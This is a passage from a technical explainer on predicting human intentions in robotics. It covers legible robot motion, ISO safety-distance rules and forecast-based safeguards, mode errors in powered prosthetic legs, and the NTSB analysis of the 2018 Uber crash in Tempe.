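A designer can also make the robot's movements easier for the person to forecast. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable movements from legible ones. A movement is predictable if an observer who already knew the robot's goal would expect it, and legible if it lets her work out the goal quickly. The two qualities can conflict, because the expected path to one cup may begin much like the path to the cup beside it.

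To plan a legible movement, the robot calculates what an observer would infer from it. It can use the same detour formula that a shared-control robot uses to infer its user's target, except that here the observer infers the robot's target. The two cups from the shared-control example are 30 cm apart, and the robot's hand starts 20 cm back from the point midway between them. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. The table gives the probability that an observer would assign to that cup after the hand has moved 5 cm, if the probability of a goal falls by a factor of e for every 5 cm of detour.

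| First 5 cm of the movement | Probability of the right-hand cup | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | 0.69 | none |
| 4 cm to the right and 3 cm forward | 0.74 | 0.25 cm |
| Directly to the right | 0.77 | 2.4 cm |

Slightly exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal clearer and barely lengthens the path. Exaggerating more adds a lot of distance for little extra clarity, and eventually makes the movement harder to understand. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limit how far a movement may depart from the expected one. In their tests with novices, exaggeration within the limit made the robot's goal easier to read, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and became less confident about what the robot was doing.

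Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested legible motion with 18 people who prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for in order to collect the ingredients that matched the cup's colour. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion and motion that only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

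When two cups stood close together, participants identified the right one in 33 per cent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because the direct path was already clear. Participants also completed orders slightly faster with legible motion, but the difference was not significant. Some guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained.

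The third kind of motion was much worse than the other two, though Dragan and colleagues made it a hard case by picking the least legible path from a small set. Participants described the robot as searching, or as having tricked them. Some leaned away from the arm or carried their ingredients around it, so a forecaster trained on people working alone would struggle here.

A robot can show its plan through touch as well as movement. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave workers a tactile device that signals the robot's planned path, because a robot that suddenly changes course and approaches can make people anxious. A worker can feel the signal even while looking at her own hands, but she has to wear or hold the device and learn what its signals mean.

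Most of the tea-makers were surprisingly comfortable with the erratic robot and kept working while its arm was moving. They complained that it was hard to coordinate with, not that it felt unsafe. Dragan and colleagues suspect that people trust a robot too much in a laboratory, where they assume somebody has made sure it can't hurt them.

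## Keeping a safe distance when the forecast may be wrong

A single bad forecast could cause a robot to injure someone working across a bench from it. Safety engineers therefore start from a rule that doesn't depend on forecasts, called speed and separation monitoring: the robot must always be far enough away, or slow enough, to stop before a person could reach it, whatever she intends to do. Marvel and Norcross explain in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (2016) that observer systems outside the robot do the monitoring.

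The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the details in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which is Part 2 of the robot standard ISO 10218, absorbed most of that specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare the old and new texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and note that the formula for the safe distance is now in a binding annex, so companies that install robots can no longer treat it as a recommendation.

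### The separation formula

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as it stands in ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance. If the person is any closer, the robot has to slow down or stop. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* replaces the first three terms with speeds multiplied by times, which are easy to calculate. Suppose the woman at the bench could approach at 1.6 metres per second while the robot's arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, braking at a constant rate.

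| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C, Z_d and Z_r | How far a hand can intrude before the sensors detect it, and errors in the measured positions of person and robot | assumed | 0.20 |
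| S_p | | | 1.09 |

The woman's own possible movement accounts for more than half of the total. The formula leaves room for her to lunge at the arm, even if she is standing still and reading the instructions.

A slower robot can come closer because it needs less time to stop. With the same brakes, the arm in this example could approach her at 0.58 metres per second from 75 cm away and at 0.23 from 50 cm. At 36 cm it would have to stop, and people who share a workbench are often closer together than that.

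### Trusting the forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the woman is about to step back to fetch a drill. If the robot relies on this forecast, it can drop the 0.64 m allowed for her movement and stay only 0.45 m away. If she walks off as fast as the robot follows, the gap never shrinks and 0.20 m is enough.

If the forecast is wrong and she moves towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second when it is 0.45 m away, they touch after about 0.18 seconds, while the arm is still moving at 0.74 metres per second. If sensor errors have used up the 0.20 m reserve, they touch before the robot begins to brake. If the arm had been 1.09 m away, the robot would have stopped with the reserve intact.

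Such errors would be too common to ignore. A robot that checks its plan every 4 milliseconds relies on 900,000 forecasts an hour. If 99.99 per cent are right, 90 are still wrong, although several of those may belong to the same movement. Most would do no harm, but only because the arm happens to be elsewhere.

### Limiting the force instead

The main alternative, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard. ISO 10218 now includes recommended limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the limits differ between a passing knock, after which a hand can move away, and a hand trapped between the robot's arm and the bench. The company installing the robot has to measure the forces and pressures, and can reduce them by rounding edges or adding soft surfaces.

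This approach needs no forecast and no estimate of how fast the person might move. But it only limits the force of a collision, and the arm may be holding something dangerous. ISO contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The same arm could be harmless carrying the tissues but burn someone when carrying the bolt. This is partly why the 2025 standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only a whole application, including the tool and the load, can qualify as collaborative.

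Force limits also restrict speed, because an arm moving twice as fast carries four times the energy. Hartmann and colleagues expect that companies needing higher speeds will often do better to keep people and robots apart. The 0.64 m in the formula is a drawback for those companies, and researchers have looked for ways to reduce it without relying entirely on a forecast.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position a person's body could occupy by a given time. If a hand can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction and the robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop, the set for that hand is a ball with a radius of 80 cm, plus a margin for measurement error.

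*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) describes how a program called SARA shield uses these sets. At each control step, the program takes the robot's intended next movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a complete stop. It then calculates the space that the arm would pass through and the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time. The robot makes the movement only if the two don't overlap. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop. Since the robot starts at rest and always has such a plan, it can always brake in time.

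This guarantees that the robot will have stopped before anybody touches it. A more permissive version also allows contact when the arm's energy is below the limits for pain and injury. The guarantee holds whatever the person intends, provided she moves no faster than the assumed maximum, errors in measuring her position stay within a limit, and the robot follows its plan closely.

The robot can still use a forecast to choose its route. If it forecasts that the woman will reach to the left, it plans to go right, and the shield checks only whether the robot could stop in time. A bad forecast then leads to more stops, not to a collision. The drawback is that the sets are large. A ball with a radius of 80 cm covers most of a workbench, and each of the woman's hands needs its own.

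### Widening the forecast when behaviour looks odd

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) keeps the forecast but adjusts the robot's confidence in it. The paper reinterprets β, the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann model, as a measure of how well the robot's model explains a person's behaviour. The robot updates β with Bayes' rule after every movement the person makes. When the person does something that fits none of the modelled goals, β falls and the forecast covers a wider range of possible movements.

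Suppose a robot considers β = 0.5 and β = 3 equally likely. The person can take a direct step that leaves 10 steps to go or a detour that leaves 12. She takes the detour, which has a probability of 0.27 if β is low and 0.0025 if it is high. The robot now assigns a probability of 0.99 to the low β, and the probability it assigns to her next step being direct falls from 0.86 to 0.73. A direct step would have raised the probability of the high β only from 0.50 to 0.58. The robot therefore loses confidence after one detour and needs about 15 direct steps to regain it. Fisac and colleagues shorten this recovery by gradually discounting old observations.

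The tests used 48 recorded walks by 16 people. A simulated quadcopter flew past a replay of each walk and rejected any route with more than a 1 per cent chance of collision. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance, and it arrived sooner than robots with a fixed high or low β, both of which came closer to the person. When people walked to a destination that was missing from the robots' list, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted β was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, the robot that adjusted β did no worse than the other two.

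The robot with a low β also came closer, even though it had the widest forecast, possibly because of how it measured risk. The quadcopter's forbidden zone was a square with sides of 0.3 m in a room with sides of 3.66 m. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance that she was in that square would be 0.7 per cent, so the robot could go anywhere and stay under the limit. (An extra margin for the quadcopter's own steering errors would raise the figure.) A forecast can therefore become so vague that every route looks safe. Reachable sets avoid this problem because more uncertainty can only make them larger.

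The method guarantees that the estimated chance of collision stays below the designer's limit. The guarantee extends to the real chance only if the model describes the person correctly at some value of β and the person does not react to the robot. The estimate also understates the risk, because it counts only the riskiest moment of a route. If three moments each carry a 1 per cent risk, the total could be 3 per cent, but the robot counts 1. Fisac and colleagues argue that constant replanning makes up for this. That is reasonable for a light quadcopter, but 1 per cent per route would be far too much for a heavy arm. The inference must also run quickly enough to be useful, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses specialised hardware to speed it up.

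### Putting calibrated regions around a forecast

Conformal prediction, which KnowNo uses to decide which options a robot should keep, can also produce a region around a forecast position. Thumm and colleagues use a neural network to forecast the positions of 13 joints at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds and to estimate the uncertainty of each position. On recordings set aside for calibration, they divide the network's actual errors by these estimates to find how many times larger than its estimate an error can be. If the estimated uncertainty for a wrist is 3 cm and this multiplier is 6, the wrist gets a ball with a radius of 18 cm. SARA shield then uses these balls in place of its worst-case sets.

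They chose a target of 99.99 per cent, for which the method needs at least 9,999 calibration examples. They then simulated the effects of failed forecasts by placing them at random around a robot 265 billion times. The table compares the size of the regions with the upper bound, at 99.999 per cent confidence, on dangerous failures.

| Method | Median volume (m³) | Volume exceeded by the largest 5 per cent (m³) | Dangerous contacts | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
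|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case speed of 2 m/s | 0.686 | 3.24 | 0 | 0.00000016 |
| Calibrated for each joint and moment | 0.090 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.00000095 |
| Calibrated for the whole forecast | 0.413 | 6.35 | 0 | 0.00000002 |
| Network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 | 0.17 | 24,722 | 0.016 |

Thumm and colleagues emphasise that their regions are 7.6 times smaller in volume than the worst-case ones. A ball would have a radius of about 28 cm instead of 55 cm, which is still a large difference at a workbench. In exchange, the bound on the rate of dangerous failures was about six times higher, though just under the limit of one per million hours that designers of such applications commonly aim for.

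The third row is arguably the better result. With a separate guarantee for each joint and moment, a forecast has 130 chances to be wrong, and in 1.3 per cent of forecasts at least one region failed to contain the joint. Calibrating the whole forecast at once reduced this to 0.05 per cent. Its median region was smaller than the worst-case rule's, and its bound on failures was lower. But some of its regions were enormous, so a robot using it would occasionally stop for no visible reason.

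As with KnowNo, the guarantee holds only for the mix of cases used in calibration. The calibration data came from half of one actor's recordings, and the test data came from one other actor. The regions calibrated for each joint missed 1.6 times as often as the target allows. Thumm and colleagues also removed all test movements faster than 2 metres per second, because the worst-case rule assumes there are none. Removing them makes the comparison fair but leaves out the sudden movements that a forecaster is most likely to get wrong.

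The low failure rates also depend on the person usually being out of the robot's path. In the simulation, she was in its path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grows in proportion, 30 minutes an hour would raise the bound on the second method's failure rate to about 12 per million hours. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs removed only 2 of the 436 forecasts that failed. In tests with a real robot arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, though Thumm and colleagues don't report the number of tests.

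The robot can also change the mix of movements. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that calibration with people who ignore the robot stops being valid once the robot's plans affect how people walk. A robot can recalibrate as it operates, but the guarantee then holds only after a long period of interaction. The paper instead proposes simulating how people would react to each plan, recalculating the regions and revising the plan, though the result is limited by how closely the simulated people match real ones.

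### Slow robots and uncertified forecasts

Worst-case rules can make a robot nearly useless. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, measured this effect in a simulation where an arm moved objects around a circuit for 15,000 seconds while recorded human movements were replayed nearby. A standard controller assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second. Two others used the person's actual speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap during braking.

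| Controller | Circuits completed | Planned points reached (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 41 | 100 |
| Predictive, free to leave its path | 994 | 63 |
| Predictive, with limits on leaving its path | 789 | 93 |

The standard robot took about six minutes per circuit, and the third took 19 seconds. Part of this gain may come from going around people, since the standard robot could only slow down or stop on its path, while the other two could also swerve.

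The third controller also had problems in a test with a live person. The arm was sometimes still moving towards the operator after the predicted gap had fallen below the 25 cm minimum. Parma and colleagues explain that people sometimes changed speed faster than the controller could estimate, and the arm could not reverse at once. They suggest a larger minimum distance, which would lose some of the time saved. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only when the person's acceleration stays roughly constant while the robot brakes, which excludes sudden movements such as reaching for a falling screw.

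The case against learned forecasts is that they are hard to prove safe. A forecaster can do well on every available recording and still fail when a new worker moves differently. Low error rates are not enough for certification either. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the general standards for safety-related control systems require validated worst-case running times and provision for hardware faults. Thumm and colleagues' system had a median running time of 66 milliseconds, which gives little indication of how long its slowest runs take. The system also has no backup hardware, so they describe their failure rate as necessary but not sufficient for certification.

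Both objections are sound, but worst-case rules have a weakness of their own that gets less attention. They assume nothing about a person's intentions, but they still depend on an estimate of where the person's hand is, and a learned vision system can get that wrong too. In Thumm and colleagues' test, the worst-case regions missed the person in 0.29 per cent of forecasts. Nobody moved faster than the rule assumed, so the misses must have come from errors in the person's estimated starting position.

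For now, the safest use of a forecast is probably to help the robot stay far enough from people that it doesn't trigger the safety rule. Lasota and Shah's adaptive robot kept further from people and still finished the work sooner. Under separation monitoring, such a robot would also have to slow down less often. Its forecaster would not need to be certified, because a separate system would still stop the arm if the forecast was wrong.

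### Predicted intentions in the standards

The separation formula includes a person's position, their speed and the errors in measuring both, but has no term for what the person intends. It therefore gives the same result whether someone is reaching for the robot arm or past it, if their hand moves the same way. The contents of the 2025 standard include no clause or annex devoted to predicting intentions.

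That leaves some doubt about whether a forecast could supply the speed in S_h. The developer of a controller that uses one would have to show that the distance remains sufficient when the forecast is wrong, and the standards for control systems would also apply to the controller's software. A test protocol described by StandICT.eu, a European project on standards, explicitly allows for a controller that predicts where the robot and the operator will soon be. It uses a high-speed camera to check that the controller prevents collisions in a set of hazardous situations. The protocol is not a standard, but certifiers could handle forecasts in a similar way, by testing the distance the robot keeps without judging whether it interpreted the person's behavior correctly.

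ISO 10218 also applies only to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, so it doesn't cover a household robot that infers what someone wants for supper.

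## Powered prosthetic legs: what a misread intention does to the wearer

A powered prosthetic leg has to support its wearer even when it predicts her next step incorrectly. Researchers have deliberately caused such errors to study how they affect wearers.

Most artificial legs are passive, meaning they supply no power of their own. A powered leg has a motor at the knee, the ankle or both, and can help lift its wearer up a stair. Each kind of ground needs a different response from the motor, so most of these legs have separate modes for walking on level ground, up and down ramps, and up and down stairs. When a wearer walks up to a staircase, the leg has to detect that she is about to climb and change mode as her foot leaves the ground. If it doesn't, the knee may bend too little for her foot to clear the first step.

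### How the leg recognises a step

The upper level of the controller chooses the mode. The lower level then makes the knee behave like a damped spring:

torque = −k × (knee angle − resting angle) − b × speed of rotation

Here k is the stiffness and b is the damping. Each mode has its own values for each phase of a stride, so in the wrong mode the knee may be too stiff when it should bend, or give way when it should support the wearer.

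*Intuitive Control of a Powered Prosthetic Leg During Ambulation* (Hargrove, Young and colleagues, 2015) tested mode recognition on seven people with amputations at or above the knee. Thirteen mechanical sensors measured the load on the leg, its motion, and the position, speed and torque of its joints. Electrodes on the skin recorded electrical signals from nine muscles in what remained of the thigh. Each time the foot landed or lifted, a classifier used these readings to predict the next mode. It had learned each person's patterns from 20 circuits of ramps, stairs and level ground, while an experimenter changed the modes by remote control.

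The researchers compared two classifiers. One took a weighted average of the latest readings, and the other also used how the readings had changed over time. The table gives the percentage of steps that each system misread. It includes results for a man whose case the same group had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. Surgeons had connected his severed nerves to muscles that still worked, so the electrodes could pick up signals meant for the missing part of his leg.

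| Sensors and classifier | Seven patients, from recordings | Seven patients, live | Nerve-transfer patient, from recordings | Nerve-transfer patient, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, latest readings | 6.3 | 14.1 | 5.9 | 12.9 |
| Mechanical, readings over time | 4.2 | not tested | 4.8 | not reported |
| Mechanical and muscle, latest readings | 3.8 | not tested | 2.1 | not reported |
| Mechanical and muscle, readings over time | 2.9 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

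Both the sensors and the classifier changed in the live test, so we can't tell from it how much the muscle signals contributed. In the recordings, where the classifier stayed the same, adding muscle signals cut the error rate from 6.3 to 3.8 per cent in one comparison and from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent in another. The nerve-transfer patient's live result is remarkable, but he was only one patient, and he had more practice with the leg than all but one of the others.

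For the seven patients, errors were more than twice as common in live use as in the recordings, partly because one error led to another. The better system mispredicted 5.7 per cent of steps after a correct prediction and 24.3 per cent of steps after an error. A wrong mode changes how the wearer walks, and the classifier was trained only on data from people whose leg was in the right mode. Shared control of a robot arm has a similar problem when the system treats the machine's own movement as evidence about the user.

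A newer study also found more errors in real time than in recordings. Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan (2025), in *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, used muscle signals from people with short residual limbs and implants anchored in the bone. The average error was 5.7 per cent in recordings and 11.6 per cent in real time. These people had less muscle to record from, so the comparison with 7.9 per cent doesn't show that recognition has got worse in ten years, but it doesn't suggest a breakthrough either.

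The error rate also depends on how researchers count errors. Ahkami and colleagues marked by hand when each participant moved from one kind of ground to another. When they allowed more leeway around those marks, the error rate fell for every participant, which suggests that imprecise marking caused some of the counted errors. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, a 2021 review, reports accuracies from 75 to 99 per cent across the field and notes that it is unclear how these figures relate to how well people walk.

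### Errors on purpose

Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang studied how a misread intention affects the wearer by programming a powered knee to make errors. NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes the tests, in which five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees walked on the knee. It made four types of recognition error, of varying length and at different points in the stride. The team asked the wearers how stable they felt and measured their balance.

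Wearers did not notice some errors, especially brief ones and those that occurred when the leg bore no weight. How much an error disturbed the wearer's balance depended on the phase of the stride and on how much the error changed the mechanical work done by the knee.

In a pilot study, one able-bodied man who had practised on the leg for 30 hours walked on a treadmill in a harness while the knee briefly switched to the wrong mode. He felt stable after every error that lasted 100 milliseconds. The table shows what he reported when the errors lasted 300 milliseconds.

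| Point in the stride | Walking mistaken for standing | Mistaken for going up a ramp | Mistaken for going down a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot just landed, knee bending | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| Foot on the ground, knee straightening | stable | unstable | stable |
| Foot about to lift | unstable | stable | stable |
| Leg swinging, knee bending | unstable | stable | stable |
| Leg swinging, knee straightening | stable | stable | stable |

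Just after the foot lands, the knee has to bend slightly to cushion the step. If it bends too little, the body jolts upwards, and if it bends too much, the knee buckles. Later in the stride, only the standing mode caused trouble, because it kept the knee from bending enough for the leg to swing forward.

Mechanical work is torque multiplied by the knee's speed of rotation, added up over time. If a wrong mode adds 5 newton-metres of torque while the knee turns at 1 radian per second, it adds half a joule of work in 100 milliseconds and 1.5 joules in 300 milliseconds. This helps to explain why brief errors did so little. The motion-sensor maker Xsens describes a test by the same laboratory in which a 100-millisecond error at heel contact left an amputee's balance unchanged, but a 300-millisecond error pitched the body forward.

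But the same amount of work matters more at some moments than at others. In the pilot, a change of 0.3 joules just after the foot landed made the man feel unstable, while a change of about 2 joules just before it lifted did not.

Zhang, Liu and Huang therefore proposed judging recognition systems by their "critical errors", the ones that disturb the wearer's balance. The main study had only seven participants, five of whom had two healthy legs. Still, the pattern makes mechanical sense, and it held in the next experiment.

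### Switching too early or too late

A leg can also switch to the right mode at the wrong moment. Falls are most common in the first three steps after the ground changes, according to research cited by Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*. They had five able-bodied men and two amputees walk onto and off an 8-degree ramp. The knee changed mode at one of ten points, from a full stride before the prosthetic foot reached the new surface to a full stride after. Each person completed 120 trials, three at each of the ten points for each of four kinds of transition.

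Nobody had to stop, but switching too early or too late made people unstable. The safe window between the two spanned several gait phases. For the able-bodied men, it ran from just before the prosthetic foot lifted until it landed on the new surface. When one amputee came down the ramp onto level ground, the knee switched only after he had put his full weight on it. It bent too far, and about 400 milliseconds later his body was rotating beyond its normal range. Someone steering a robot arm can push back against a wrong guess, but this man was already relying on the knee to hold him up.

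The measurements again showed that how much change in the knee's work people tolerate depends on the phase of the step. When the amputees walked onto the ramp and the switch came too late, the knee's work changed by 0.010 joules per kilogram of body weight while they stood on that leg alone. This was outside the range people had tolerated for that phase in the earlier study. A change of 0.122 joules per kilogram during the swing, about 12 times as large, was within the range for the swing.

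Zhang, Liu and Huang suggest that designers could use this range to check when a leg may safely switch, without extensive tests on people. Every switch that felt unstable took the work outside the range in at least one phase. However, they report the work only for unstable switches, so the check might also reject many safe ones. Wearers reported every disturbance that the measurements of rotation detected, and some that the measurements missed.

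### A lower error rate, but how much safer?

Hargrove and colleagues later sorted the errors from live use by their effect on the patient. The table gives each group as a percentage of all steps.

| Effect on the patient | Example | Mechanical sensors, latest readings | Mechanical and muscle sensors, readings over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | level walking mistaken for going up a ramp | 3.54 | 2.05 |
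| Noticed, but kept walking | level walking mistaken for going down a ramp | 9.71 | 5.19 |
| Had to stop | level walking mistaken for climbing stairs | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The better system made 44 per cent fewer errors overall, but errors that stopped people fell by only 0.15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Comparing only the overall rates would make it seem nearly twice as safe. It was certainly more pleasant to use, because moderate errors fell by almost half, and all seven patients preferred it.

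The worst errors totaled 33 in 4,783 steps, about one in 145. The circuits contained far more ramps and stairs than most people meet in a day, so the rate at home could be much lower. But these were fit patients in a laboratory, with an experimenter ready to switch the leg back to level walking by remote control. The trial recorded how often people had to stop, which is an indirect guide to how often they would fall on their own stairs.

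The sorting was also subjective, and the paper is inconsistent about stair descent. In one place it counts confusion between level walking and stair descent as moderate, and in another it describes patients who had to stop and try the stairs again. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* identifies the top of a staircase as a place where an error is especially likely to cause injury.

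### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to have the leg change mode slightly after the foot lands or lifts, which gives the classifier more readings to use. In a test with three above-knee amputees, a delay of 90 milliseconds cut the error rate in recordings from 1.30 to 0.42 per cent and did not worsen their walking. They used the immediate system on the first day and the delayed one on the second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The leg stays in the old mode during the delay. On a ramp, the safe window for switching is long enough to allow this, but nobody has established how late a leg can switch at the foot of a staircase.

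A leg can also fall back on level walking whenever its prediction is uncertain. This works well for going up a ramp, although the wearer gives up some help on the slope. Patients never noticed the difference, and Ahkami and colleagues point out that some commercial legs have no ramp mode. Merging modes also makes an algorithm look more accurate. One algorithm's error rate, tested on recordings of healthy walkers, fell from 14.3 to 2.6 per cent when its designer counted walking up and down ramps as level walking, but Hargrove and colleagues' patients did notice errors on the way down. On stairs, falling back on level walking is itself one of the errors that made people stop.

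Many commercial legs have the wearer choose the mode, with a key fob or an exaggerated movement, instead of inferring it. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a 2015 review, presumes that manufacturers do this for safety, since the worst outcome of a wrong inference is a "catastrophic loss of balance". Switching modes this way requires the wearer to slow down or stop at every staircase.

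Hargrove and colleagues suggest weighting the classifier against the most serious errors. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.40 to climbing stairs, 0.35 to level walking and 0.25 to going up a ramp. An ordinary classifier picks stairs, and the wearer has to stop if that is wrong, which has a probability of 0.60. If it picks level walking instead, she has to stop only if there are stairs, which has a probability of 0.40, because mistaking a ramp for level ground does no harm. Level walking is the safer choice even though it is wrong more often (0.65 against 0.60), so the weighting can raise the error rate while protecting the wearer. As with the threshold for fetching forks, the best choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Somebody has to estimate that for each wearer, and serious errors are too rare to supply much data.

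Other designs do without discrete modes. In *Stand-Up, Squat, Lunge, and Walk With a Robotic Knee and Ankle Prosthesis*, muscle activity measured by one electrode on a hamstring sets how hard the knee pushes, and the same activity produces more torque when the knee is more bent. Two amputees used the leg to stand up, squat, lunge and walk, and it did not have to recognise any of these activities. *Continuous neural control of a bionic limb restores biomimetic gait after amputation* (Song, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) presents a controller for a powered ankle that imitates how a biological ankle would respond to the wearer's muscle activity at the same angle and speed.

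Such a leg can't mistake a floor for a staircase. Clinicians also don't have to tune the knee and ankle separately for each of five modes, a burden that Simon, Ingraham and colleagues (2014) describe in *Configuring a Powered Knee and Ankle Prosthesis for Transfemoral Amputees*. But the wearer's muscles now have to control the joint throughout the stride, so a poor signal can affect any part of it. *Decoding phantom limb movements from intraneural recordings* (2026) argues that signals from the skin are not specific or robust enough for fine control of a leg, and investigates electrodes implanted in the nerves as an alternative, though these require surgery.

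A controller can also avoid abrupt switches by adjusting the joint continuously as the stride progresses. Best, Seelhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The clinical effects of the Össur Power Knee*, tried this kind of control on a commercial knee with seven amputees. They write that a lack of compelling evidence of clinical benefit is holding back powered knees in general. Until that evidence improves, someone who gets around well on a passive leg has little reason to accept even rare errors on the stairs.

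## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian whose goal was never predicted

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Although the car was not an assistant, the crash is relevant because official investigators had a record of what its software predicted she would do, and could trace how the wrong predictions contributed to the crash.

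The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of transport accidents but does not assign blame, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the car as a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

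### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median on its left. The radar first detected her when the car was about 107 metres away, and after that the main evidence came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path | Car's response |
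|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stays still | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stays still | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between staying still and following the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stays still | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
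| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

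At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was and planned to pass it on the right. Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass.

### Why the predictions were wrong

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and from a goal that depended on its class. A goal here was little more than a direction of travel. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane. An object classed as "other" got no goal, and the software assumed it would not move. Pedestrians got no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, because the design did not account for people crossing elsewhere.

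Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object that had never moved, although she was walking quite steadily. The NTSB's measurements of the road imply that she covered roughly 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second. A simple extrapolation from her first two seconds of movement would have put her in the car's lane at about the moment of impact.

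The lost history explains only part of the failure. The software's classification of her didn't change from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, when she would have walked nearly 2 metres sideways. Yet it still predicted that she would follow the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it had assigned her than to her movement, although the NTSB notes that the software used more factors than the published timeline lists.

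The missing goal is also only a partial explanation. If the software had consistently recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross, even without a goal. The NTSB is not entirely clear about why the software never predicted this. It blames the lack of a crosswalk in one place and the general difficulty of identifying objects in another.

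Uber could have foreseen that pedestrians would cross outside crosswalks, a behaviour it had left out of the software's list of goals. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they had come across people crossing this way. Uber had also trained the operators with motorised dummies that stood in for such pedestrians.

### A second without braking

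By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted a collision. By design, it then took no evasive action for one second, under a rule Uber called action suppression. The rule applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but no alarm alerted her when the second began.

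If the danger remained after that second, the car braked hard only when it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

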